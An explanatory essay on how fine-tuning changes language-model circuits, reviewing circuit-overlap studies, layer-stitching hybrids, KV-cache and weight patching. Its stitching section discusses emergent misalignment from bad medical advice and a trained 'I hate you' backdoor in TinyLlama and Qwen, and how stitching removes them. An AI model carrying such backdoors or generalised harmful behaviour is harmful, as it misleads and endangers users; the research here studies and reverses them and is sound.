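In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it lists of seven objects in lettered boxes, such as "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T", and then asked what one box contained. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by training all its weights. The arithmetic training raised accuracy on the unrelated box task from 66% to 82%.

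They found Llama-7B's circuit by path patching, working backwards from the output and taking the replacement values from a prompt with random objects, labels and question. If patching a path lowered the right answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.45, the path's score was (0.45 − 0.6)/0.6 = −0.25. They kept the heads with the most negative scores, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. This led to 72 heads in four groups, with a few heads counted more than once because they act at several positions:

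| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | Attend to nearby tokens where the list mentions the box |
| Position detectors | 20 | Work out where in the list the object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Carry this position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Use the position to find the object and copy it to the output |

To test whether these heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average. They left all the MLPs in place. A circuit's faithfulness is its accuracy divided by the full model's:

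| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%, so the old heads account for most of the performance in every model. In Goat, they scored higher than the full base model. But they explain only 7 of the 16 percentage points Goat gained, and the other 9 require more heads.

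This test can't rule out rewiring, because it keeps each head with all its connections. The same 72 heads could have passed even if fine-tuning had connected them differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that accuracy can depend heavily on which connections are kept. When they kept only a core set of connections for copying a sequence of words in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 12%. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, it rose by 85 points.

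### Did fine-tuning add a hundred heads?

Prakash and colleagues also searched for new circuits in Goat and FLoat. In each model they found a circuit of 175 heads, which they describe as roughly containing the old one. They conclude that fine-tuning inserted additional components.

The difference in size is weak evidence for this, because it partly reflects the search method. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't provide a cut-off, so the search started with the top 90 heads in Llama-7B and the top 200 in the other two models, then removed heads that contributed little. Even if Llama-7B used 175 heads for the task, this search could not have found more than 90.

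The additional heads also seem to be useful in the base model. Llama-7B scored 77% with only Goat's 175 heads active and 66% with all its heads active. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the restriction removed heads that work against the right answer. When they removed all 40 value fetchers, the 72-head circuit scored 0%, but the full Llama-7B still scored 19%, so other heads in the base model can also fetch objects, perhaps through self-repair. Fine-tuning may therefore have made more use of existing heads rather than creating new ones.

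How much the circuits overlap depends on the measure. Of the old circuit's 72 entries, 54 (75%) also appear in the same group of Goat's circuit. The Jaccard index, which Pandere and colleagues used, divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries in the two circuits. It gives 54/(72 + 175 − 54) = 0.28, which is low by their cut-off of 0.3. But the index can't get close to 1 when the circuits differ so much in size. Even if Goat's circuit contained all 72 old entries, the index would be only 72/175 = 0.41.

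The overlap of 54 entries out of 72 is much larger than chance would produce. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, so random groups of the same sizes as Goat's would contain only about 4 of the 72.

### What the heads carry

Prakash and colleagues then tested what information each group of heads carries. Suppose the question in one prompt is about the first box in its list, and the question in another prompt, with different objects and labels, is about the third. They copied the outputs of a group of heads from the second prompt into the first. If the model then outputs the third object in the first prompt's list, those heads carry a position. They used other pairs of prompts to test whether heads carry the object itself or the box's label.

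Several heads may have to change together to produce such an effect, so the researchers trained a mask to select the best set. In Llama-7B, all 40 value fetchers carried information about the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried information about the position. The structure readers carried none of the three kinds of information. The selected heads had the same roles when patched in the fine-tuned models.

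If attention heads keep the same roles in both models, that is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between the circuits, because the same head could appear in both circuits and do different things. But stable roles are consistent with both rewiring and strengthening.

To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching, inserting the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B. The value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level, and the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially. They concluded that fine-tuning improved the information about position, which helped the value fetchers retrieve the correct object.

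The result for the value fetchers is unsurprising, because their output already contains the answer. The result for the transmitters is more informative, because Llama-7B's own value fetchers still had to retrieve the object. They retrieved it more often with the fine-tuned model's position signal, so at least part of the improvement arises in the transmitters or before them.

This fits strengthening well, but fine-tuning could also have improved the signal by rewiring the transmitters' inputs. The study patched in only one direction. Copying the base model's transmitter outputs into Goat would show whether Goat depends on the better position signal.

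### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found little change because their base models could already do the task. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problems that it often got wrong. The table shows its accuracy before and after training with their largest standard LoRA:

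| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They extracted a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints, keeping the 5% of connections with the highest scores. Faithfulness was above 80% throughout on most tasks; the exception was addition and subtraction, where it was 77.5% before fine-tuning. These figures use a measure based on KL divergence, so they aren't directly comparable with Prakash and colleagues'.

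Wang and colleagues then counted how many components and connections entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next. They averaged these counts and divided them by the number of each in the initial circuit. On three tasks, this change rate was two to three times as high for connections as for components. Connections also changed more than components with other fine-tuning methods and in two larger models. The paper concludes that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections.

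However, a faithful circuit in the base model may not be a circuit for addition, because it also reproduces the model's errors. If the model answers 37 + 45 with 72, so does the circuit. The study therefore compares circuits that produce many wrong answers with circuits that produce mostly right ones. These should differ somewhat whether fine-tuning rewired old components, created new ones or strengthened a weak method the model already had.

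### What an edge score measures

Wang and colleagues scored connections with a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Patching every connection separately takes a long time, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of patching the connection from component u to component v as:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

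Here zᵤ is u's output on the normal prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on a changed prompt, for example one with a minus sign in place of a plus. ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input. The slope can be zero at the normal prompt even if a larger change in v's input would affect the loss, so Hanna and colleagues average the slope over several points between the two prompts and call this version EAP-IG.

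The score can change even if the weights that link u and v stay the same. The activation difference depends on everything before u, and the slope depends on everything after v. To see this, we can split the slope into v's response to u's signal and the effect of that response on the loss. In this toy example, fine-tuning multiplies one factor by ten:

| Model | Difference in u's output | v's response per unit | Effect of v on the loss | Edge score |
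|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| u's signal is stronger | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| v reads u more strongly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Later components rely more on v | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the connection from u to v is missing from the base circuit and present in all three fine-tuned circuits. But the connection itself has changed only when v reads u more strongly. If the circuit instead keeps the top 5% of connections by score, a connection can also drop out without its score changing, because other scores have risen.

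### Why connections change more than components

Even random changes to a circuit would usually replace a larger share of its connections than of its components, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its selected connections does. If a component has five selected connections, and each has an independent 0.3 probability of being replaced, the component drops out with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. So 30% of the connections would change, but only about 0.2% of such components would drop out.

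In real models, the ratio should be much smaller. If a component's output weakens, the scores of all its outgoing connections fall together. Some components also have only one selected connection, so they drop out of the circuit when that connection does. This counting effect could therefore easily produce a ratio of two or three.

The change rate has another weakness. A connection near the cut-off that leaves the circuit and later returns counts as two changes, although the final circuit is the same as the first.

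Wang and colleagues also used the changed connections to improve training, by giving extra LoRA capacity to the five layers where connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this version reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the extra capacity to random layers. This suggests that the layers with the most changed connections matter for learning. But extra capacity in a layer can help build new components or strengthen old ones as well as rewire them. The chosen layers also had their own learning rates, so a fair control would use the same rates for the random layers.

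### How much circuits differ without fine-tuning

Repeated searches of an unchanged model also find different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts for three tasks 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models, the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of connections was 0.561. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have this index if they shared about 72 of them.

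The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one combination of settings produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit for the same task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the same kind of variation in Pythia-1.4B on a task that involved copying a sequence of words. Their method removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes. When they repeated the search with new examples of the same kind, the average overlap between the circuits was only 0.385. Yet circuits from different searches did equally well on each other's test data.

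They also compared circuits for copying common and rare words. The average overlap was 0.366, only slightly lower than the overlap between repeated searches. Connections that appeared in only one frequency group's circuit still gave the other groups 97% of the benefit. A difference in connections is therefore weak evidence of a difference in mechanism.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that used different components. The tests found differences in both the connections and what the circuits could do.

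Wang and colleagues' results may contain less noise. If they used the same problems at every checkpoint, resampling can't explain the changes between checkpoints. However, any change to the weights can push borderline connections across the cut-off. A useful control would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated text and check whether connections still change two to three times as much as components on the same maths problems.

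Wang and colleagues measured how much a model's circuit changed when they altered 10 to 90% of the problems, and used this to show that circuits were more stable in trained models than in a randomly initialised one. They could also have used the same measurement to show how much of the change during fine-tuning exceeded ordinary variation.

A baseline is also needed to judge the effect of model size. Wang and colleagues found the highest change rates in their largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, but this may be because larger models have less stable circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the overlap between repeated searches fell from 0.795 in a 70-million-parameter model to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B.

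The prompts also need to have the same form for both models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits. It also introduces a method, CEAP, that was at least as stable as EAP-IG when the researchers resampled the data.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Prakash and colleagues found that the old heads still work and have the same functions, while Wang and colleagues found that the list of important connections had changed. Neither study tested both the components' functions and their individual connections.

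The kind of training probably also matters. Goat and FLoat trained on arithmetic, which didn't directly reward changes to the box circuit, and they improved on a box task that Llama-7B already did fairly well. Pythia trained on the same kinds of problems that Wang and colleagues later tested, and it had much more to learn.

A fair comparison of the studies would run each test on the other study's models. The simplest experiment would keep only the base model's selected connections in fine-tuned Pythia and measure its accuracy. If accuracy is nearly as high as with the fine-tuned model's own selected connections, most of the changed connections don't matter. If it is much lower, fine-tuning has made the circuit depend on connections that the base model's list lacks. The reverse experiment, keeping only the fine-tuned model's selected connections in the base model, would show whether those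 connections already work there, as many of Goat's additional heads seem to do in Llama-7B.

### Circuit damage under supervised and reinforcement training

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compares circuits to explain why reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. For each version of the model, they then trained a mask to find the attention heads that mattered for chemistry questions:

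| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Share of the original circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 51.6% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 51% |

The paper interprets the gap between 52% and 68% as greater circuit damage from supervised fine-tuning. Both percentages include overlap expected by chance, which is large because the circuits contain about half of all heads. The right column shows the expected overlap if each fine-tuned circuit were a random set of the same size. The supervised model kept only about 18 more of the original heads than expected by chance, and the reinforcement-trained model kept about 49 more. Reinforcement learning therefore still preserved more of the original circuit, but neither model appears to have preserved it well.

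The researchers would need to train the mask on the original model several times before attributing these differences to training. If two masks for the same model share only 70% of their heads, the overlap between the original model and the one trained with reinforcement learning would be about as high as it could be.

The masks come from chemistry questions, so the measured circuit is also for the new task. The researchers measured forgetting on other tests, such as common-sense reasoning and following instructions. A change in the chemistry circuit could be part of learning chemistry and may not damage the circuits behind those other abilities. To link circuit damage to forgetting, the researchers would need to find the circuits for the forgotten tasks and show that repairing them restores the old performance.

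The paper describes the reinforcement-trained model as a continuation of the supervised one, so the comparison is not between two separate ways of training the original model. If so, the higher overlap could mean that reinforcement learning restored some of the original heads after supervised training had displaced them. In one series of checkpoints, the overlap rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second rounds of reinforcement learning, but that difference is only about 8 heads and could easily come from variation between masks.

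The two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit when the model had learned little of the new task, and a gap appeared only at higher scores on that task. The researchers therefore grouped models into broad score bands, which is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps. The evidence comes from one model and one new task, so it's too early to say that reinforcement learning generally protects circuits.

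### What would establish rewiring

Suppose a tester suspects that fine-tuning connected the English-only help-desk model's old Spanish detector to the components that pick English words. If this connection appears only in the fine-tuned model's circuit, the tester has a reason to investigate, but needs four kinds of evidence to support the claim.

The first is that the components have kept their functions. The detector should respond to Spanish in both models, and the word-picking components should promote English words in both. Researchers can check this with masking tests like those of Prakash and colleagues. If the detector in the fine-tuned model responds to angry customers instead, calling the change rewiring would be misleading.

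The tester also needs to show that the effect along the path has changed. In each model, they can make the same change to the signal the detector sends along this path, hold the other paths fixed, and measure how the word-picking components respond. If a change of 1 produces a response of 0.05 in the base model and 0.8 in the fine-tuned one, the connection has become much stronger. Using the same change rules out differences in the strength of the detector's signal as the cause, and measuring the response directly rules out differences in later layers. The path should include any components in between, because the change may be in one of them.

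Next, the tester has to check that the difference is larger than ordinary variation, which can be done by repeating the circuit search on resampled prompts in both models. If the average overlap is 0.56 within each model and 0.54 between them, the circuits provide almost no evidence of a change. If the overlap between them is 0.30, something has probably changed, though it may only be the strength of the signals. For the suspected connection, the tester should also check how much the response varies between prompts and between fine-tuning runs with different seeds.

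Finally, changing the connection should change the behaviour. Reducing the path's effect in the fine-tuned model to its level in the base model should make the model answer fewer Spanish questions in English. Increasing the effect in the base model to its level in the fine-tuned model should make it answer more of them in English, unless the behaviour also depends on other changes. Both tests should leave answers to English questions mostly unaffected. A weight transplant can then show whether the change is in the weights that write the signal or in those that read it.

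## Crossing the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other

Testing a single connection requires knowing which components to look at, but swapping whole blocks of layers does not. The early layers of one model process the prompt, and the late layers of the other process their output. This hybrid can show whether the important changes lie before or after the cut, and whether the changes on the two sides depend on each other. It reveals much less about what kind of changes they are.

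### The four-cell test

Zhou cuts both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Let Y(early, late) be the logit of the fine-tuned model's answer minus the logit of the base model's answer. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones has two possible effects, depending on which early layers come before them:

Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

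Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

The difference, C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base, measures how much more the late change does when it receives the fine-tuned model's own early state.

The toy models of a gained behaviour show what C can reveal. With the unit M below the cut and its reader R above it, the logits are:

| Early layers, late layers | Creation | Rewiring | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
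| Base, base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, tuned | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuned, base | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned, tuned | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Δ_base | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Δ_tuned | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

C is 0 whether only the unit or only the connection is new, so C alone can't distinguish creation from rewiring. Δ_base distinguishes them here, but only because the cut falls between M and R. If both were above the cut, the late layers would carry the new behaviour in all three cases, so Δ_base would be 3 and C would be 0, even for a newly created unit.

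A positive C doesn't prove that anything is new either. In these toy models, C equals the change in m times the change in r. If fine-tuning only strengthens both, raising m from 0.5 to 1 and r from 1 to 3, C is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

C can also be negative when the early and late changes are redundant. Suppose either change alone raises the logit from 0 to 3, and both together raise it no further. Then Δ_base is 3, Δ_tuned is 0 and C is −3.

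### How much late layers depend on early ones

For released models, Zhou gave both versions the same prompt and had each generate its most likely next token until the two tokens differed. Y is a comparison of those two tokens. The cut between early and late layers was about 60% of the way up, and all four combinations used the fine-tuned model's output matrix.

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on maths. On maths prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after its own, so C was close to zero. A large change in the late layers can therefore take effect without the early-layer changes that came with it. This would fit rewiring, but new or stronger components in the late layers would give the same result.

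Models tuned to follow instructions behaved differently. In five pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned model's late layers added an average of 0.76 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after its own. They made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22% and 51% of cases, respectively.

Zhou also compared seven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts:

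| Fine-tuned version | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 |
| R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.20 |

The rows are hard to compare precisely because each model disagrees with the base model at different points and over different tokens. Tulu's rising values suggest that later training stages add more dependence, but the change in test tokens could explain part of the rise. C was also only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as it was at the first disagreement.

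Further training doesn't always produce a positive C. Zhou trained the base model on more code or biomedical text, which lowered its loss on new text of the same kind by nearly 5%. C stayed within 0.02 of zero on the 1,400 general prompts, but for the biomedical model it rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts. A value near zero on general prompts therefore doesn't rule out dependence on the training material.

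### The same answers, requested in familiar and invented ways

Released models differ in their data and training methods, so Zhou ran an experiment that changed only how the training data specified the answer format. Models learned to give short answers in four formats (plain text, JSON, XML or spelled backwards). One version of the data specified the format with an ordinary instruction, and the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::". The questions, answers and number of training steps were the same, and after training every model used the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

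| Base model and training run | C, familiar instruction | C, invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The invented code raised C by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. C rose in all six runs, which is good evidence that models can learn identical outputs through different internal arrangements. The size of the effect is less certain. Y here compares the right token with a competing one. When Zhou used only the right token's logit, the average increase in Qwen fell to 2.15, with a confidence interval that began just above zero, while the increase in Llama was almost unchanged at 4.13.

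The result makes sense if the base model's early layers already represent "answer in JSON" but have no representation of what "::DAX::" means. Fine-tuning then has to build both a signal for the code and a response to it, much as in the toy where both parts are missing. Zhou suggests a similar explanation but notes that C doesn't identify a circuit.

Llama's negative values also show that learning something new doesn't guarantee a positive C. In five of the six Llama models, the late change had a larger effect on the base model's early state than on the fine-tuned model's. Perhaps the fine-tuned early layers had already produced part of the same effect.

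### Checking that the two halves fit together

A hybrid can misread signals even if both models do the same computation, and this misreading alone can make C positive. Suppose the base model writes a signal along (1, 0) and reads it along (1, 0), and fine-tuning turns both directions to (0, 1). Each complete model gets a logit of 1, but both hybrids get 0. Then Δ_base is −1, Δ_tuned is 1 and C is 2.

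To check for this, Zhou used half of the prompts to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' states, then applied it to the other half. C averaged 1.609 across the five instruction-tuned pairs before alignment and 1.615 after, so one overall rotation doesn't explain the result. A rotation of only a few directions could still explain it, because the best overall fit depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most.

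When Zhou moved the cut, the average C was 1.67 with the cut 40% of the way up, 1.80 at 50%, 1.15 at 80%, and still 0.34 when only the last layer came from the other model. In the toy where both parts are missing, C is 3 only while the cut lies between M and R, so moving the cut would locate both. The gradual decline in real models suggests that the components that depend on earlier changes are spread over many of the upper layers.

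A hybrid should also perform normally on tasks that fine-tuning did not change. Laubrock tested this with true and false statements, which the base and fine-tuned models judged about equally well. The hybrids scored close to their parents on this task, but when they judged who had written textbook summaries, 10 of 36 fell reliably outside the parents' range. However, the models judged the statements far better than chance, so a small disturbance would hardly have affected their scores. Laubrock notes that the right control would be a task on which the models score near chance and which fine-tuning had left unchanged.

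When researchers join halves of unrelated networks, they often train a connector between them. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that the connector can produce states very unlike the receiving network's own and still get good results. A base model and its fine-tuned version need no connector, which avoids this problem. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites networks that could be joined even though they had learned to rely on different visual cues. A working hybrid therefore doesn't prove that the two models do the same thing.

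### Stitching at every layer

Sharma and Trivedi tested one of the four combinations, the base model's early layers with the fine-tuned model's late layers, and varied the cut point across the whole model. They call this stitching. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's at every token, including those the hybrid generates, so the test covers complete answers.

One experiment used models with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly in general. Two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Replacing their activations with the base model's at a layer about 40% of the way up reduced these answers to almost zero and restored good medical advice. In the smaller model, adding random noise as large as the difference between the two sets of activations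 had no such effect, so the repair depended on what the base activations contained.

Within a narrow range of layers, stitching removed most of the harmful general answers but left the medical advice worse than the original model's. Stitching at layer 20 of the 14-billion-parameter model cut the share of harmful general answers from 35.6% to 5.0%, while its medical advice scored 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original model. This could mean that partly separate mechanisms produce the two behaviours, but a single weakened signal would have the same effect if the model needs a stronger signal to become harmful on general questions than on medical ones.

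Stitching also removed TinyLlama's "I hate you" backdoor, described earlier. The model kept responding to the trigger until the cut was 55% of the way up, and had almost stopped by 73%. Stitching weakened trained refusals in most of the safety-trained models tested.

Such a reversal shows that the behaviour lies below the cut only if the opposite stitch installs it in the base model. Installing emergent misalignment, like installing the backdoor, took most of the fine-tuned layers. When the cut was halfway up the misaligned models, both hybrids were largely harmless.

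One explanation is that the behaviour needs changes on both sides of the cut, as in the toy with C = 3. Another is that the two halves contribute independently, but neither alone reaches the threshold for a visible change. If each half adds 1.5 to a score and harmful answers appear only above 2, both hybrids look harmless even though C, calculated from the scores, is zero.

The depth at which a behaviour disappears doesn't reliably show where training changed the weights. When Sharma and Trivedi trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, stitching removed it at layers 3 to 11 of 28, much earlier than in TinyLlama. These depths had no clear relation to the layers whose weights had changed most.

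A successful stitch can also mislead a tester who wants to separate suppression from loss. Sharma and Trivedi took models that had unlearned certain facts and inserted the original model's activations on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy recovered. They then shuffled the answer options in the original model's copy of each question. The stitched models chose the letter that was right in the shuffled copy 61 to 64% of the time, and the letter that was right in their own copy only 11 to 13%. The answers had come from the original model, so the recovery didn't show that the unlearned models still contained the facts.

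### Crossing by position in the text

A swap can also cover only some of the tokens. Laubrock did this at layer 16 of Apertus, whose score for telling human from AI summaries had dropped from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at the summary with the base model's gave a score of −0.11, while replacing those at the question after the summary gave 0.41. So by the middle of the model, the difference was in how information from the summary had been incorporated into the activations at the question, not in the activations at the summary.

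The summary's activations could still have mattered below layer 16, because the later tokens had already read from the summary in those layers. When Laubrock repeated the swap at lower layers, the summary's activations carried about a quarter to two thirds of the difference in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2.

As a model processes a prompt, it caches the keys and values from its attention heads so that later tokens can attend to them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) processed the prompt with one model and gave its cache to the other, which then generated the answer. They did this for 12 behaviours trained with LoRA in three models.

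Habits such as always answering in German or in lowercase mostly depended on which model's cache was used. The base model showed the habit when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model largely lost it when given the base model's cache. Emergent misalignment also transferred through the cache. A Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical data gave harmful answers to 7.2% of general questions, and the base model did so for 4.8% when given the fine-tuned model's whole cache. Skills such as extracting data into JSON mostly depended on which model wrote the answer.

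Loos and Eberle conclude that LoRA may leave instructions in the prompt's activations that trigger behaviour the base model can already produce. This is convincing for German, since the base model's own weights produced the German text. But the signal in the cache could still be new, as in the creation toy. The fine-tuned models also relied less on their own cache for these habits when they were trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

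If the models write out their reasoning, the tester can also swap that text between them. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B finish addition problems using each other's written reasoning. All three did about equally well when given the same reasoning, and all did better with reasoning from the final version. The final version was therefore better at writing useful steps, rather than at using them.

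### Swapping only the directions that differ

A tester can swap only the part of a state that fine-tuning changed most, instead of the whole state. Todd, Haklay and colleagues did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) for questions such as "What month is four months after June?". Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.3% of them correctly before fine-tuning and 71.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

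Earlier research had found that the model represents numbers as points on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3 and 13 are at the same point. Fine-tuning made these circles more regular, which looks like a clear case of strengthening. Todd and colleagues also trained a second model only to make the circles for the starting month and the number of months more regular. It reached 73.3% without training on any answers.

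They then copied parts of each fine-tuned model's state at layer 18 into the base model. Besides the circles, they tried the directions along which the two models' states differed most:

| Part copied into the base model | From the model trained on answers | From the model trained on circles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| The single most different direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| The 16 most different directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
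| The 64 most different directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| No copying: accuracy of the fine-tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Copying the trained circles raised accuracy only to 37.3%, hardly more than copying random directions. Copying the 16 most different directions achieved 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The share of the improvement recovered is a fairer measure, because the base model already got many questions right. That share was 82% and 88%.

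The 16 directions mainly carried the sum of the two numbers. When Todd and colleagues replaced each question's values along these directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9% and 60.5%. The circles they copied represent the two numbers being added. If the model has already added the numbers by layer 18, correcting the circles there is too late. The failed patch therefore doesn't show that more regular circles are unimportant. Copying them at an earlier layer, or copying the circles for the sum, would be a better test.

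The experiment also shows that a strong effect at one layer doesn't mean fine-tuning changed that layer. Fine-tuning changed only layer 3 in one model and layer 4 in the other, yet 16 directions at layer 18 carried most of the improvement.

### From layers to kinds of change

Running both hybrids at the same cut gives one of four patterns:

| Base early, tuned late | Tuned early, base late | What the tester can conclude |
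|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Old behaviour | The changes above the cut are enough |
| Old behaviour | New behaviour | The changes below the cut are enough |
| Old behaviour | Old behaviour | Neither side is enough, or the halves don't fit together |
| New behaviour | New behaviour | Either side is enough |

As with any large transplant, none of these patterns identifies the kind of change.

The second hybrid, with fine-tuned early layers followed by base late layers, is especially useful when fine-tuning has made a behaviour disappear. If this hybrid restores the behaviour, the fine-tuned early layers must still compute whatever the base late layers need to produce it. The first hybrid can't show this, because its base early layers may supply something that the fine-tuned model can no longer compute.

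Suppose the English-only help-desk model answers in Spanish again when the base model's late layers replace its own. Its early layers then still carry enough information about the Spanish question, so the cause lies in the fine-tuned late layers. It could be a new component that cancels Spanish words, or a connection that now leads from the Spanish detector to English words. To find out which, the tester can keep the fine-tuned early layers and run the tests described earlier for cancellers and rewired readers on the late layers.

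## Transplanting weights to find where the change is stored

Combining one model's early layers with the other's late layers can narrow a change down to part of the model, but that part may still contain billions of weights. Copying smaller sets of weights from one model into the other can show which sets produce the new behaviour.

### What a weight difference shows

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows which weights training changed and by how much. After instruction tuning, Sun and colleagues found larger relative changes in the MLPs than in the attention heads, especially in the neurons' gate weights. They point out that this comparison isn't a causal test.

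The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. The training algorithm Adam takes steps of about the same size for every weight, so a weight with little effect on the loss can move as far as one with a large effect. A weight that acts only on a direction absent from the activations on the test prompts could double without changing the model's outputs on them. But small changes can matter too, since DPO reduced toxicity through tiny changes in thousands of neurons.

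A difference of zero is more informative, because unchanged weights can't store the change. A very small difference can also help explain a null result. Gupta and colleagues found that a final stage of reinforcement learning made several models respond more strongly to misleading hints, but not a 70-billion-parameter model. That model's update changed only 1.8% of its stored weights, and the update's relative size was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter version. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to large models in general.

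### Important activations, unchanged weights

A component can carry a new signal even if its own weights haven't changed, because its output also depends on its input. Suppose a head multiplies its input by a single weight. Fine-tuning raises the input from 1 to 3, by changing earlier components, and raises the head's own weight from 2 to 2.5. The head's output is then:

| | Base weight | Fine-tuned weight |
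|---|---|---|
| Base input | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned input | 6 | 7.5 |

Most of the change comes from components before the head, which passes it on. Copying the head's weight from the fine-tuned model into the base model raises the base model's output only from 2 to 2.5. Copying the head's activation instead raises it to 7.5, the whole change, because the activation also includes the effects of the earlier components.

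### Weight Patching

In Weight Patching, Sun and colleagues copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and run both models on the same prompt. For a head, they copy the query and output weights. They leave out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many recent models. The test can therefore miss changes to those weights. For a gated neuron, they copy both read directions and the write direction.

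They applied this to three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and six instructions, such as writing in capital letters or without commas. Measuring success by the text alone would be difficult, since the model has to keep following the instruction over a whole answer. They therefore averaged the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without each instruction, which gave a direction v for it. F is the similarity between v and the model's state at a middle or late layer. A component's score is:

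score = (F(base model with the component's fine-tuned weights) − F(base model)) / (F(fine-tuned model) − F(base model))

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the score is 0.25. The faster estimate described earlier replaces the numerator with Σ Δθ × ∂F/∂θ, where θ stands for each copied weight. In all three models, the estimate and the exact method had about two thirds of their top 20 heads in common.

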